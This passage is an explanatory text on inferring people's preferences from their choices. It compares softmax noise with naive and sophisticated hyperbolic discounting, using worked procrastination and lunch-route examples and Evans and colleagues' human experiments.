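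This happens because on impatient days the two distant sums are worth only $1 and 40 cents to her, so noise strongly affects her choice. On patient days they are worth $4 and $6.40, and she still usually waits. With a fixed exponential discount factor, noise can bring her choices closer to an even split as the payments move further into the future, but it cannot reverse which payment she chooses more often.

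In two experiments, this model accounted for individuals' choices between dated payments better than hyperbolic models did. This weakens the case for hyperbolic discounting where the evidence is that people switch from the smaller, sooner payment to the larger, later one as both move further into the future. *Noise and Bias* raises the possibility that some other supposed biases are also regularities in the noise.

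### Failures that are too predictable

Softmax noise alone explains the smoker who wishes to quit less well. The textbook's smoker, Fred, knows the health risks and knows from experience what the cravings are like, so false beliefs explain his smoking poorly. In a model where beliefs change only with evidence, he could briefly come to believe that smoking is good for him only if he received evidence for it, and a craving changes what he wants without giving him new information about the world.

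Suppose that not smoking today is the better option for Fred. Softmax never gives the worse of two options a probability above one half, however low α is. Even at α = 0, he would smoke thirty days in a row only about once in a billion months. An onlooker who sees such a streak and allows only for noise must therefore conclude that Fred prefers to smoke.

The textbook's other main example is people who always plan to finish assignments early but finish just before the deadline. Independent random errors would scatter the finishing dates rather than consistently delay them until the deadline. If starting today were the better choice every day, a person who had not yet started would have at least a 50% chance of starting each day, and most assignments would be under way within a day or two.

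Noise that is high enough to explain such failures also predicts too many others. At α = 0.1, Carol turns into donut shops, but she also picks the worse of any two options 27% of the time when they differ by 9.8 units of utility, whether she is choosing a lunch or a train home. Fred, by contrast, has one reliable weakness and otherwise chooses competently.

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the single noise parameter with one that varies from state to state, so a person could be erratic beside a donut shop and careful at the station. This answers the objection about the rest of Fred's life. But the probability that he chooses against his preference still cannot exceed one half, so the model cannot explain his smoking every day when he prefers not to.

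*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) drops the assumption that errors are independent, arguing that softmax predicts people badly because it misses systematic links between their actions over time. It instead uses a probability distribution over policies, which are rules for what to do in every situation, and infers a person's policy from her actions. Someone with a bad policy repeats her mistake, so smoking every day for a month no longer has to be explained as thirty independent errors. But the repeated mistake could be of any kind, such as always walking past donuts that she wanted, so the proposal doesn't explain why habits like Fred's so often favour the earlier reward.

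## How joint inference works, shown on work left to the last day

Softmax noise does not easily explain a lapse that recurs every day. Hyperbolic discounting easily produces such lapses, but only when the utilities fall in the right range. An observer rarely knows whether noise or discounting caused a lapse, and joint inference lets the observer weigh both explanations without assuming one in advance.

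The textbook applies joint inference to someone who leaves a job until the last possible day. Her behavior is hard for an observer to interpret because, until that day, she acts exactly like someone who never intends to do the job.

### The hypotheses and their posterior

A hypothesis about a person, written θ, fixes five things:

- U, her utilities
- α, her noise parameter
- b₀, what she believes about the world at the start, such as whether the noodle shop is open
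- k, her discount constant
- ν, whether she is naive or sophisticated about her discounting

The textbook represents a non-discounter by setting k to 0, where naive and sophisticated agents behave identically.

Once θ is fixed, the recursion for expected utility gives a softmax probability for every action the person could take in every state. As with Carol's walks, multiplying these together for the actions she took gives the probability of her whole behaviour, and Bayes' rule turns that into the posterior:

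P(θ | a₀, …, aₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(a₀ | s₀, b₀, θ) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, bₙ, θ)

Here sᵢ is her state at step i and aᵢ is her action there. Her belief at that step, bᵢ, is b₀ updated on everything she has seen since. If she knows everything relevant from the start, we can omit the beliefs, and only U, α, k and ν remain.

The formula contains no delays because the discounter takes each real action at delay d = 0, so every factor in the product uses her choice at d = 0. Delays still affect each factor through the recursion, because she evaluates her options by simulating what would follow, and the simulated steps are at delays 1, 2, 3 and so on.

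An onlooker who kept measuring the delay from day 1, and so scored the action on day 5 at d = 4, would be scoring the plan she made on day 1. That would be a serious mistake if she is a naive discounter, because naive discounters don't carry out such plans.

### Trying every combination

Utilities, α and k can take any value in a continuous range, and no simple formula gives the posterior over all of them. Evans and colleagues give each unknown an independent uniform prior between two bounds, replace the range with a grid of separate values, and compute the posterior on the grid exactly. The procedure is simple:

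1. Take one combination of values and compute the person's softmax probabilities in each state she passed through.
2. Multiply together the probabilities of the actions she took, then multiply by the combination's prior.
3. Repeat for every other combination.
4. Divide each result by the total, so that they add up to one.

The answer has no sampling error, but it can assign probability only to values on the grid. Five unknowns with ten values each already make 100,000 combinations, and each additional unknown, such as the utility of one more restaurant, multiplies that by ten.

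For each combination, the program has to solve the person's whole planning problem, which can be slow. The textbook illustrates this with an agent that steps left, steps right or stays put on a line. A plain recursion branches three ways at every step, so its running time grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Most of its work is repeated. For example, there are three ways to be back at the starting point after two steps, and the recursion solves the rest of the problem from scratch for each. If the program stores each answer when it first computes it, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of states and steps. For a discounter, it stores answers by delay as well as by state, because the same meal has a different value from two steps away than from five.

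### Why finely tuned explanations lose

The onlooker often wants to compare whole kinds of explanation, such as "she is naive" and "she doesn't discount". For each kind, he averages the likelihoods of all its combinations of values, weighting each by its prior. A kind of explanation that fits very well for a few values and badly for the rest gets a low average.

Suppose one explanation gives the observed behaviour a probability of 90% if a certain utility lies in a range that holds 5% of the prior, and zero otherwise. Its average probability over the prior is 4.5%. A rival explanation gives the behaviour a probability of 10% whatever the utility is, so its average is 10%. The rival is more than twice as well supported, although the first explanation at its best fits nine times better. Averaging over the prior automatically penalises an explanation that fits only in a narrow range. This is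 why temptation ranks below some rival explanations for the lunch walks in Evans and colleagues' model.

Averaging over possible utilities barely lowers the probability of the observed actions under a very noisy agent, because such an agent gives some probability to every course of action whatever its utilities are. But when there are many choices to make, it never gives much probability to any one course.

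The penalty depends on the width of the prior, which the modeller chooses. With k = 1, Alice's walk to Donut North had a chance of about one in six when the delayed benefit of the vegetarian meal could be anything from 0 to 40. If the benefit could be anything from 0 to 400, the chance would be about one in sixty, so the naive explanation would lose nine-tenths of its support even though Alice did the same thing. A comparison between kinds of explanation is therefore only as good as the reasons for the bounds, and the reasons for a uniform prior between two convenient numbers are usually weak.

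### Ten days to do a job

In the textbook's procrastination problem, a person can do an unpleasant job on any day before a deadline. The work lowers her utility by 1 on the day she does it, and a reward R arrives one day later. Each day of waiting lowers the reward by 0.1. The inference program runs for ten days and reserves the tenth for collecting the reward, so she has nine chances to work. It applies the deduction for waiting only when the reward arrives, so someone who never works ends up with a utility of exactly 0.

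With R = 4, a person who doesn't discount or make errors works on day 1, for a total of 3, because each day of delay would lower that total by 0.1.

In this example, an exponential discounter either works immediately or never works. If working today has positive value to her, working tomorrow has less, because she multiplies its value by δ and the reward has also shrunk. If working today isn't worth it, working tomorrow isn't either, because the reward will be smaller.

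Now give the job to Alice, the naive discounter, with k = 2, R = 4 and no random errors. On day 1 she compares two plans:

- work now: −1 + 4/3 = 0.33
- wait, and work tomorrow: −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45

Putting the job off by a day reduces the weight of the effort from 1 to 1/3, which saves her 0.67. It also reduces the weight of the reward from 1/3 to 1/5, and this loss plus the waiting cost comes to 0.55. The delay reduces the effort's weight more because the effort is closer than the reward. She therefore waits, fully expecting to work on day 2.

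On day 2 she makes the same comparison with slightly smaller numbers and waits again. The advantage of waiting grows from 0.11 on day 1 to 0.21 on day 8. Day 9 is the last day, so she can no longer wait. Working is worth −1 + 3.2/3 = 0.07 and not working is worth 0, so she does the job. Without discounting, her total is 2.2 instead of 3.

Beth, the sophisticated discounter, has the same k and R. She reasons backwards from her last chance to do the work, predicting for each day what she would actually do next if she waited.

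| Day | Working now | If she waits, she will work on | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.07 | never | 0 | work |
| 8 | 0.10 | day 9 | 0.31 | wait |
| 7 | 0.13 | day 9 | 0.26 | wait |
| 6 | 0.17 | day 9 | 0.21 | wait |
| 5 | 0.20 | day 9 | 0.18 | work |
| 4 | 0.23 | day 5 | 0.39 | wait |
| 3 | 0.27 | day 5 | 0.31 | wait |
| 2 | 0.30 | day 5 | 0.26 | work |
| 1 | 0.33 | day 2 | 0.45 | wait |

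On day 5, waiting would mean waiting until day 9, and four days is too long to be worth it even to her, so she would work. Knowing this, she would wait on days 3 and 4, because day 5 is close. On day 2, day 5 is three days away, so she would rather work than wait. On day 1, she knows she will work the next day, so she waits once and then works.

Alice and Beth do the same thing on day 1, for the same reason and with the same value of 0.45 in mind. On day 2, both would like to leave the job until day 3, which would be worth 0.43, but only Alice believes that she would do it then. Alice therefore waits, while Beth works on day 2 without any outside commitment because she fears a long delay.

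Alice's behaviour also depends on the reward, R. She works on day 9 only if R is above k + 1.8, and she doesn't start on day 1 only if R is below 2k + 0.9 − 0.1/k. For k = 2, R must therefore be between 3.8 and 4.85, and for k = 4, between 5.8 and about 8.9. The two limits meet at k = 1, and at lower k there is no reward for which she waits eight times and then works. If she makes no errors, a person who puts off a job for this long must therefore discount steeply.

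### The onlooker's view with two days left

The textbook compares two models of the person doing the job. One assumes that she doesn't discount. The other allows her to be a non-discounter or a naive hyperbolic discounter, and leaves out sophisticated ones. Both know the costs of working and waiting, and both have to infer the rest from these priors:

| Unknown | Possible values | Prior |
|---|---|---|
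| R | 0.5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | equal |
| α | 0.1, 1, 10, 100, 1000 | 10%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 30% |
| k, where the model allows discounting | 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 | equal |

This makes 40 combinations for the model without discounting and 200 for the model with discounting. The observed person waits eight times and then works, as Alice did. Each model updates its posterior after every day.

On day 9, after eight recorded waits and with two days left, the model without discounting assigns a probability of only 0.005 to the person doing the job at the last minute. The model that allows discounting assigns about 0.2. The textbook asks whether readers would confidently rule out a last-minute finish, and most people who know students would not. This argument relies on intuition rather than a test on data, but it is hard to disagree with.

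The figure of 0.005 arises because a non-discounter who wants the reward is very unlikely to wait eight days in a row. With R = 4 and α = 10, she waits on about 22% of days, so the probability of eight waits in a row is about six in a million. With α = 1, it is about one in 600. With α at 100 or above, she almost never waits at all.

The only reward on the grid below the cost of the work is 0.5. A person with that reward and an α of 10 or more waits eight times with a probability of about 99% or higher. The probability that the reward is 0.5, summed over all values of α, therefore rises from 12.5% to about 40% after one wait and 99% after eight. Under the model, she almost certainly doesn't care enough about the job to do it. The remaining chance that she works at the last minute comes almost entirely from α = 1 or 0.1, where her choices are noisy enough that she could either work or wait.

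Why doesn't the other model give a higher probability than 0.2? The textbook offers two reasons. The person may be a non-discounter after all, or she may discount so steeply that even at the last minute the reward doesn't outweigh the effort. A count over the grid shows how much each reason matters. If the person hardly ever errs, 16 of the 40 pairs of R and k lead her to wait eight times:

| k | Rewards for which she then works | Rewards for which she never works |
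|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | none | 0.5 |
| 1 | none | 0.5, 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5, 2, 3 |
| 4 | 6, 7, 8 | 0.5, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

She works at the last minute in 4 of the 16 cases (25%), and the noisier agents in the prior lower this to about 20%. Only one of the other twelve cases involves no discounting, so the first reason explains very little. In seven of the twelve, the reward is worth more than the effort, but she discounts too steeply to act on it. In the other five, the reward is 0.5.

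The 0.2 thus depends a good deal on which values are on the grid. If k could only be 0 or 4, three of the nine remaining cases would end in work, and the probability for someone who hardly errs would be a third. But the contrast with 0.005 would hold for any reasonable choice of k values that includes some steep ones, because steep discounting is what lets a person want the reward and still wait.

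### After she has done the work

When the person works on day 9, both models have to revise what they inferred. The textbook describes the changes in words and graphs, and the priors above imply roughly these averages:

| | After eight waits | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting: average R | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| No discounting: average α | 460 | 0.7 |
| Discounting allowed: average R | 2.9 | 6.2 |
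| Discounting allowed: average α | 500 | 570 |

A day earlier, the model without discounting described an almost perfect maximizer with no interest in the job. It now describes someone who values the reward at nearly five times the effort but acts almost at random. Without discounting, only extreme noise can explain why a person who wanted the reward would pass it up day after day.

Even its new estimate of the reward R, 4.8, mostly reflects the prior, under which R averaged about 4.4. The actions of a person this noisy reveal very little about her tastes.

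In the model that allows discounting, the estimate of the reward also rises a lot, which makes sense because she has just done a job she might have skipped. The estimate of the noise barely changes in practice, since an α of 500 and an α of 570 both describe a person who hardly ever errs. The probability that she doesn't discount falls from 20% at the start to about 7% after eight waits and about 0.2% after the work, and k = 4 ends up with about three-quarters of the posterior probability.

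The same averaging now favours the more complicated explanation. The model that allows discounting gives the full record an average probability of about 0.056, and the one without discounting gives about 0.0005, a ratio of about 110 to one. The first model is ahead even though it spreads its prior over five values of k, three of which are nearly useless here. The need to match R to k also lowers its average, since its best combinations give the record a probability close to 1. The best combination on the grid for the noise-only model gives the record a probability of only about 0.002.

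The coarse grid slightly understates how well noise can explain the record, because α jumps from 1 to 10. Someone with R = 0.5 and α = 3, who doesn't think the job is worth doing and finally does it by mistake, would produce the record with a probability of about 0.003. That is higher than for any noise explanation on the grid, but still far too low to close the gap.

What the onlooker does next would depend on which account he accepts. If he thinks her choices are close to random, he has no particular reason to expect her next job to be late. But if he thinks she is a naive discounter, he should expect her to leave a similar job to the last day again, and to be sincere each time she promises to start tomorrow.

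### Reasons for delay that neither model contains

Joint inference can attribute behavior only to the mechanisms included in its hypotheses. In the procrastination problem, these are noise, discounting and not caring about the job, but real people also put off work for other reasons.

In *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, Chebolu and Dayan (2024) looked at 173 psychology students who had to take part in at least seven hours of research studies during a 16-week semester. Some finished early, some worked steadily, and some left nearly everything until the deadline. Chebolu and Dayan simulated agents with softmax noise to see which mechanisms could produce each pattern.

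One of them was ordinary exponential discounting. If the students feel the reward only when the grades arrive at the end of the semester, they can delay the effort without delaying the reward. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 per week therefore plans from the start to leave the work until near the end, and it sticks to that plan.

This reverses the result for the textbook's problem, where an exponential discounter works at once or never. The results differ only because the reward comes at a different time. An onlooker who wrongly assumed that the reward came a day after the work would see the late finish and infer that the student discounted hyperbolically, even though the student's plan was consistent.

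Chebolu and Dayan also simulated an agent that discounts effort more steeply than reward, with factors of 0.5 and 0.9 per week. Both discount curves are exponential, but together they make the agent's plans inconsistent over time. It plans to begin in two weeks, and two weeks later it plans to begin in another two. It behaves much as Alice does, even though the model has no hyperbolic discounting. Students may also have been waiting for a study that interested them, as some said they had.

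These simulations show that each mechanism could produce late work, but not how many students' late work each one explains. Chebolu and Dayan compared the shapes of the simulated and real work curves by eye instead of computing a posterior for each student. Their comparison still suggests that a late finish on its own is weak evidence for hyperbolic discounting, even when it strongly favors hyperbolic discounting over noise.

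The onlooker can add any other mechanism that he can write down as a way of planning. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2024) describes a way to infer people's goals together with a limit on how much computation they can spend on planning, whereas standard models add the same amount of noise to every optimal choice. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) sets out the similar problem of estimating biases in what people pay attention to.

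The textbook's own small example is about people who plan only a few steps ahead. A person repeatedly chooses between an option that always gives chocolate and one she hasn't tried. The untried option gives either champagne every time, worth 20, or nothing every time, and she thinks the chance of champagne is 30%. The onlooker sees her take the chocolate.

If she plans well and has nine choices left, she should try the other option once unless chocolate is worth more than about 16 to her. With only two choices left, the threshold is about 9. A model that assumes good planning therefore infers a stronger taste for chocolate the more choices she has left. If she looks only one step ahead, any value above 6 is enough to explain her choice, however many choices remain. A model that allows for short-sighted planning can therefore explain her reluctance to explore without inferring that she loves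 chocolate.

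## What the inference concludes from the restaurant paths, and how people explain them

An onlooker who watches someone walk to lunch sees at most three choices, compared with nine when someone puts off a job for eight days and then does it. His conclusions about the walk therefore depend more on which explanations he allows.

Suppose the onlooker knows the street map and watches a stranger walk to lunch. As before, a donut gives her 10 on arrival and −10 afterwards, the vegetarian meal gives her −10 on arrival and a delayed benefit v, and each step costs 0.1. He thinks v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40. Before she sets off, he therefore puts the chance that she prefers the vegetarian meal at 75%, where "prefers" means that it gives her more in total without discounting. He also thinks she is equally likely to be one of three kinds of person:

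- a naive discounter with k = 1 who makes no errors
- a sophisticated discounter with k = 1 who makes no errors
- a noise-only agent whose α is 0.1, 1, 10 or 100, with equal probability

Averaged over v, these people take the four possible walks with the following probabilities.

| | Donut South | Naive path | Sophisticated path | Direct path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive discounter | 37% | 16% | 0 | 47% |
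| Sophisticated discounter | 41% | 0 | 12% | 47% |
| Noise-only, α = 0.1 | 32% | 9% | 36% | 23% |
| Noise-only, α = 1 | 17% | 11% | 34% | 39% |
| Noise-only, α = 10 | 19% | 7% | 9% | 65% |
| Noise-only, α = 100 | 26% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 74% |
| Noise-only, average | 23% | 7% | 20% | 50% |

### What one walk reveals

The onlooker can now infer what she prefers, but his answer depends on which kinds of person he thinks she could be. The table gives his probability that she prefers the vegetarian meal.

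| Path he sees | Discounters only | Noise-only agents only | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive path | 100% | 22% | 78% |
| Sophisticated path | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| Direct path | 100% | 99% | over 99% |

The assumptions matter most for the naive path, where the woman walks past the nearer donut shop and eats at Donut North. An observer who explains mistakes only by hyperbolic discounting is certain that she prefers the vegetarian meal, because only a naive discounter who set out for that meal would end up at Donut North. An observer who explains mistakes only by random noise thinks she probably prefers donuts, because walking past the nearer shop is a much smaller mistake than stopping for a donut when she prefers the vegetarian meal.

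If he allows all three kinds of agent, he assigns 71% probability to the naive discounter and 29% to the noise-only agent. His 78% probability for the vegetarian meal is an average of two opposite interpretations of the same walk.

For the sophisticated path, however, noise is the likelier explanation, at 62% against 38% for the sophisticated discounter, because the long road is only 0.2 worse than the short one and noisy walkers often take it. Both explanations imply that she probably prefers the vegetarian meal, so the onlooker can be almost sure of her preference without knowing whether she was avoiding temptation.

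The direct path is almost no evidence about which kind of person she is, and each kind still has a probability of about a third. It is evidence about her tastes, because a discounter with k = 1 walks straight past Donut North only if the vegetarian meal gives her at least 11.3 more in total than a donut. For the naive path the difference has to be between 4.7 and 11.3, and for the sophisticated path between 6.4 and 11.3.

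These results also depend on the value of k. With k = 0.5, the naive discounter's share after the naive path falls from 71% to 57%, and with k = 2 it rises to 79%. The sophisticated discounter's share after the sophisticated path is 22% at k = 0.5 and 50% at k = 2. Both shares are higher at k = 2 because steeper discounting allows a wider range of v to produce the walk, which makes the walk more probable.

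### Seeing the same walk three times

If the woman takes the naive path on three separate days, the noise-only share falls from 29% to 4%, because a noisy walker would have to make the same mistake each day, while an error-free discounter would take the same path every time. For the sophisticated path, the share falls from 62% to 21%, so the sophisticated discounter becomes the more likely explanation.

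Seeing more naive paths doesn't correct an onlooker who has ruled out discounting. After three, he is 98% sure that she prefers donuts, up from 78% after one. After the same three paths, the onlooker who allows all three kinds is 96% sure that she prefers the vegetarian meal, and the two have disagreed more with each new path.

### Other tastes that explain the paths

So far the onlooker has assumed that the two donut branches are equally good and that nobody likes walking. If he drops either assumption, ordinary tastes can explain both paths without noise or discounting.

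Suppose first that she may like one branch better than the other. This adds a fourth kind of person, who neither errs nor discounts and whose favorite is equally likely to be Donut South, Donut North or the vegetarian restaurant. This person takes the naive path about a third of the time, twice as often as the naive discounter. If all four kinds are equally likely beforehand, then after one naive path the probability is 59% that she simply likes Donut North best, 29% that she is a naive discounter and 12% that the path was due to noise.

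An onlooker who knows that both branches sell the same donuts would give this explanation a lower prior. If his prior for it is a tenth of his prior for each of the others, its posterior probability is 13%. The result then depends mostly on what he knows about chain stores.

A taste for walking explains the sophisticated path even better. Suppose the fourth kind of person gains 0.1 from each step instead of losing it. She then takes the long road 76% of the time, because she takes it whenever she prefers the vegetarian meal and even when she very slightly prefers donuts. With equal priors, the posterior probability after one sophisticated path is 71% for this explanation and only 11% for the sophisticated discounter.

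A taste for walking can also explain the naive path. Someone who likes walking and clearly prefers donuts will choose Donut North because it is one step further away. With equal priors, this explanation has a posterior probability of 51% after one naive path, compared with 35% for the naive discounter.

Seeing the same walks again does not favor hyperbolic discounting over a taste for Donut North or for walking, because a person with either taste would also take the same walks every day. To distinguish these explanations, an observer would need to see her on other streets or know something about her beforehand.

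### The full model's conclusions

Evans and colleagues let the utilities, k and α vary at once, and every agent in their model can make errors. For the naive path, they assumed that the agent is fully informed and likes both donut branches equally. They found that either the noise is very high or the agent is naive. If she is naive, she must value the vegetarian café more than the donut shop, but not too much more.

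The amount of noise needed to explain the naive path depends on the penalty for an extra step. In the example above, the penalty is only 0.1, so a donut-lover with α = 10 still walks past Donut South 27% of the time. If the penalty were 1, she would do so about once in 22,000 walks, and noise could explain the naive path only at a much lower α.

For the sophisticated path, the model links the utility of the vegetarian café to k. If the utility is low, no value of k explains this path well, because the agent would go to the nearest donut shop. If the utility is very high relative to k, she could take the short road without giving in to temptation. The path is most probable when the utility is between these extremes.

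Evans and colleagues plotted this part of the posterior for k from 0 to 2 and for vegetarian utilities from 4 to 16. A joint posterior keeps information that separate estimates of utility and k would lose. For example, one walk may leave both quite uncertain, but an onlooker who later learns that the woman is patient can immediately rule out the higher utilities.

### A shop that she thinks is open

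A person can also take a strange route because she has a false belief. In the textbook's map, the noodle shop is one step off the long road, and the first four steps of the sophisticated path also lead toward it. If the shop is closed and the walker doesn't know it, she may set out for noodles, find the shop closed and carry on to the vegetarian restaurant. Her path is then the same as Beth's, with no temptation involved.

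Evans and colleagues allowed for this by treating the walker's beliefs as another unknown. The inferred belief and the inferred taste then depend on each other. If she was confident that the noodle shop was open, the walk is most probable when she likes noodles a lot, since otherwise she would not have gone that way. If she thought it was closed, her taste for noodles doesn't affect the probability of the walk, so the walk is no evidence of whether she likes them.

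The naive path has a similar explanation. A woman who doesn't know that Donut South is open will go to Donut North if she prefers donuts. In the example with v between 0 and 40, someone with this false belief who neither errs nor discounts takes the naive path about 26% of the time, compared with 16% for the naive discounter. The path is more likely under the false belief because this explanation requires only a preference for donuts.

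This comparison takes each explanation's main assumption as given, so it doesn't account for how likely the woman was to be unaware of Donut South. If she works next door to it, the false belief is a poor explanation, however well it predicts her route.

### Donuts twice, salad once

In the next example from Evans and colleagues, the same person chooses lunch three times. She eats at the donut chain twice and at the vegetarian café once, taking the sophisticated path to the café. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that she prefers the vegetarian café, although someone who only counted meals would conclude that she prefers donuts.

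Counting her choices is misleading because a hyperbolic discounter may often choose the restaurant that gives her less total utility. Someone who eats donuts whenever they are close by, but takes a long detour when that lets her avoid them, may well prefer the salad. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts and has to treat the detour as noise. It also makes vague predictions about what she will do next, because it has inferred a lot of noise.

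The posterior probability that the agent prefers the vegetarian café is 0.59, which is close to even, and Evans and colleagues report that it rises when they lower the prior probability of high noise. To see why, suppose for illustration that the agent certainly prefers the café if discounting explains the three meals, and has a 30% chance of preferring it if noise explains them. A posterior of 0.59 then means that discounting has a probability of about 41%. If a lower prior on high noise raised that to 60%, the posterior for the café would be 0.72.

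The example therefore shows that the most frequent choice need not be the preferred one, but it is weak evidence of which restaurant she prefers. An observer who initially thought noise was more likely could reasonably conclude that she prefers donuts.

### How people explain the same walks

Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the walks. They reasoned that people have a lot of practice working out what others want, at least in simple, familiar situations, so human judgments could serve as a standard for the model.

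In the first experiment, 120 people took part in two groups, one for each path. They knew that the walker had accurate information about the restaurants, and they had seen two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the vegetarian café. They then rated the plausibility of four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. Evans and colleagues chose these explanations from a pilot study, where people often gave them when explaining the walks in their own words.

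People rated giving in to temptation as the top explanation for the naive path and avoiding temptation as the top explanation for the sophisticated path. The alternatives were that the walker wanted variety after eating at the café before, liked the donut shop, or liked taking a long walk.

The earlier walks matter a lot for interpreting the naive path. In the example with three kinds of person, an onlooker who already knows that the woman prefers the vegetarian meal assigns noise a probability of only 8% after a naive path, compared with 29% without that knowledge. The participants had been told enough to make temptation the natural explanation of this path. For the sophisticated path, the same knowledge barely changes the probability of noise, which stays at about 60%.

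None of the alternative explanations that Evans and colleagues describe was a plain mistake, so the ratings compare temptation with other tastes and not with noise. The pilot study offers some indirect evidence about noise, since carelessness should have been among the common explanations if people had often attributed the walks to it. People seem to look for a reason when they see an odd route, even where a model in which a detour lowers utility only slightly would attribute the route to chance.

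### When nothing is known about the walker

In the second experiment, participants saw only one walk, without the earlier walks or the assurance that the walker was well informed. The two donut branches could differ in quality in the naive version, and the noodle shop was closed in the sophisticated version. This time people wrote their own explanations, 31 for the naive path and 40 for the sophisticated one. Evans and colleagues sorted these explanations into four categories and matched each category to a property of the agents in their model.

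| Explanation | How the model expresses it |
|---|---|
| The walker doesn't know that the nearer donut shop is open | Belief that it is open is below 15% |
| The walker wrongly thinks that the noodle shop is open | Belief that it is open is above 85% |
| The walker likes the further donut shop better | Its utility is higher than the nearer shop's |
| The walker gives in to temptation or avoids it | The agent is a naive or sophisticated discounter |

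One participant wrote of the naive path that "the temptation was too much to fight". Another thought the walker didn't know about the closer branch. Few answers fell outside the four categories.

False beliefs and plain preferences ranked above time inconsistency as explanations for the paths, both in the model and among participants. In the model, this is because temptation produces these paths only for a narrow range of utilities, while an explanation such as "she likes the further shop better" makes them much more probable.

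People may have reached the same ranking for a different reason. Not knowing about a shop is a common and simple mistake, and it may come to mind sooner than a struggle with temptation. The experiment recorded which explanations people gave, but it could not show whether they weighed how many sets of tastes would fit each one.

The model's scores also leave out how plausible each property was beforehand. For each property, Evans and colleagues computed the probability of the observed walk given that property, then rescaled the four results to add up to one. Participants presumably also considered how often people are wrong about opening hours or get tempted by donuts. Comparing the model with participants is fair only if participants found the four properties about equally likely before they saw the walk.

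Evans and colleagues report that the model and the participants agreed on the three highest-scoring properties for each path. With only four properties, two random rankings would have the same top three one time in four, and would match this way on both paths one time in sixteen. The agreement is encouraging, but it isn't a demanding test of the model.

### Do people just count meals?

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches and judged whether the walker preferred the vegetarian café or the donut shop. Of these people, 54% said the café, and Evans and colleagues compare this figure with the model's 0.59.

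The result counts against the idea that people always assume the most frequent choice is the favourite. If everyone had followed that rule, nobody would have chosen the café, but about 27 people did. The result is much weaker evidence that people lean towards the café. If all 50 had guessed by tossing a coin, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that at least 27 chose it.

Evans and colleagues give a 95% margin of error of 7 percentage points, and the resulting range already includes an even split. If each person gave one answer, the usual formula gives a margin of about 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 68%.

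The two numbers also measure different things, since 0.59 is one observer's degree of belief and 54% is a share of people. If every participant had given the café a probability of 0.59 and named the likelier option, all 50 would have named the café. The shares would match if people named each option with a probability equal to their belief in it, or if their beliefs differed and happened to split in that proportion. The experiment does not distinguish these cases. Asking each person to rate their confidence would have allowed a better comparison.

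Evans and colleagues suggest that participants saw the detour as an attempt to avoid temptation and inferred the walker's preference from that. They base this on the first two experiments, where other people explained the same detour. But participants could have chosen the café without thinking about temptation, by the simpler inference that effort is a sign of liking. Someone who walks nine steps for a salad presumably wants it. In the example with three kinds of person, even an onlooker who allows only for noise is 94% sure, after seeing one sophisticated path, that the walker prefers the vegetarian meal.

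### What agreement with human judges can show

The walker in these experiments was a figure on a map with no real tastes. The experiments can therefore test whether the model explains behaviour as people do, but not whether the model's or the participants' explanations are true.

A model could match people's explanations and still be wrong if people share a bias, such as being too quick to see self-control in what others do. The model would then infer that Beth was avoiding temptation when she had only taken a wrong turn, and its agreement with people would look like success. Evans and colleagues recognised this problem and listed finding an alternative to human judgment as a priority for later work.

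The restaurant names on the map may also have helped participants recognise temptation, since most people know that donuts are tempting and that people go to a vegetarian café when they are trying to eat well. The model's inference used only the route and a prior over utilities. If the restaurants had been called A and B, fewer people might have mentioned temptation. An experiment with neutral names would show how much of the explanation came from the path itself.

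Evans and colleagues wanted to show that ignoring biases leads to errors in simple, uncontrived, everyday situations. The lunch walk is simple and everyday, but it requires quite particular conditions, as the model's low scores for temptation confirm. A small map also leaves out much of the evidence a real onlooker would use, such as whether the walker slowed down at the donut shop, looked in the window, or complained about the meal later.

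Still, the experiments are evidence that people don't explain each other's behavior by noise alone. Participants readily explained odd routes by beliefs, tastes and temptation, and they gave different explanations when they knew different things about the walker. A model that treats every departure from the best route as random error can't reproduce those explanations, even if it predicts the walker's route well.

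### How people learn preferences from choices

Other research supports the broader idea that people infer preferences by inverting a model of how people choose. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* compared participants' inferences with those of such a model and found that the two agreed. Its second experiment repeated and extended a 1974 study by Newtson. Participants saw pairs of choices and judged which was stronger evidence of a preference. The model predicted their judgments, including a result that earlier accounts could not explain.

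In a third experiment using the same method, participants did not expect people to maximize utility perfectly. This expectation affects how much they should learn from each choice. An onlooker who expects perfect choices learns the customer's ranking of salad and donuts from her first order, and learns nothing more from a second identical order. If he allows for errors, he also learns from the second order. In the earlier lunch-counter example with α = 2, a second donut order would raise his probability that she prefers donuts from 65% to 93%.

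People therefore seem to allow for imperfect choices as well as for temptation. It is still unclear how they weigh the two when both could explain the same act. Evans and colleagues' first experiment could have tested this by including "she took a wrong turn" in the list of explanations. Varying the length of the detour would have made the test more informative. If people's reasoning matches the softmax model, they should readily accept a mistake as the explanation for a detour of two steps, but not for one of twenty.

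Any such comparison also needs a model of the situation. For the restaurant problem, Evans and colleagues wrote one by hand, including the streets, the restaurants and the kinds of agent. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025) presents a system, LIRAS, that automates much of this work. LIRAS uses neural networks to turn descriptions and images into a symbolic model of the situation, then uses Bayesian inference to infer an agent's mental states. This makes it easier to model situations beyond one small map, but such a system could explain Alice's donut by temptation only if its possible agents included time-inconsistent ones.

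## Which patterns of behaviour separate noise from discounting

A single lunch choice rarely shows whether a person made a mistake (noise) or gave in to temptation (discounting). An observer can learn more by watching her choose again or by changing the distances, stakes or options. Noise and discounting then lead to different behaviour, although each of these tests can mislead.

### Repeating the walk

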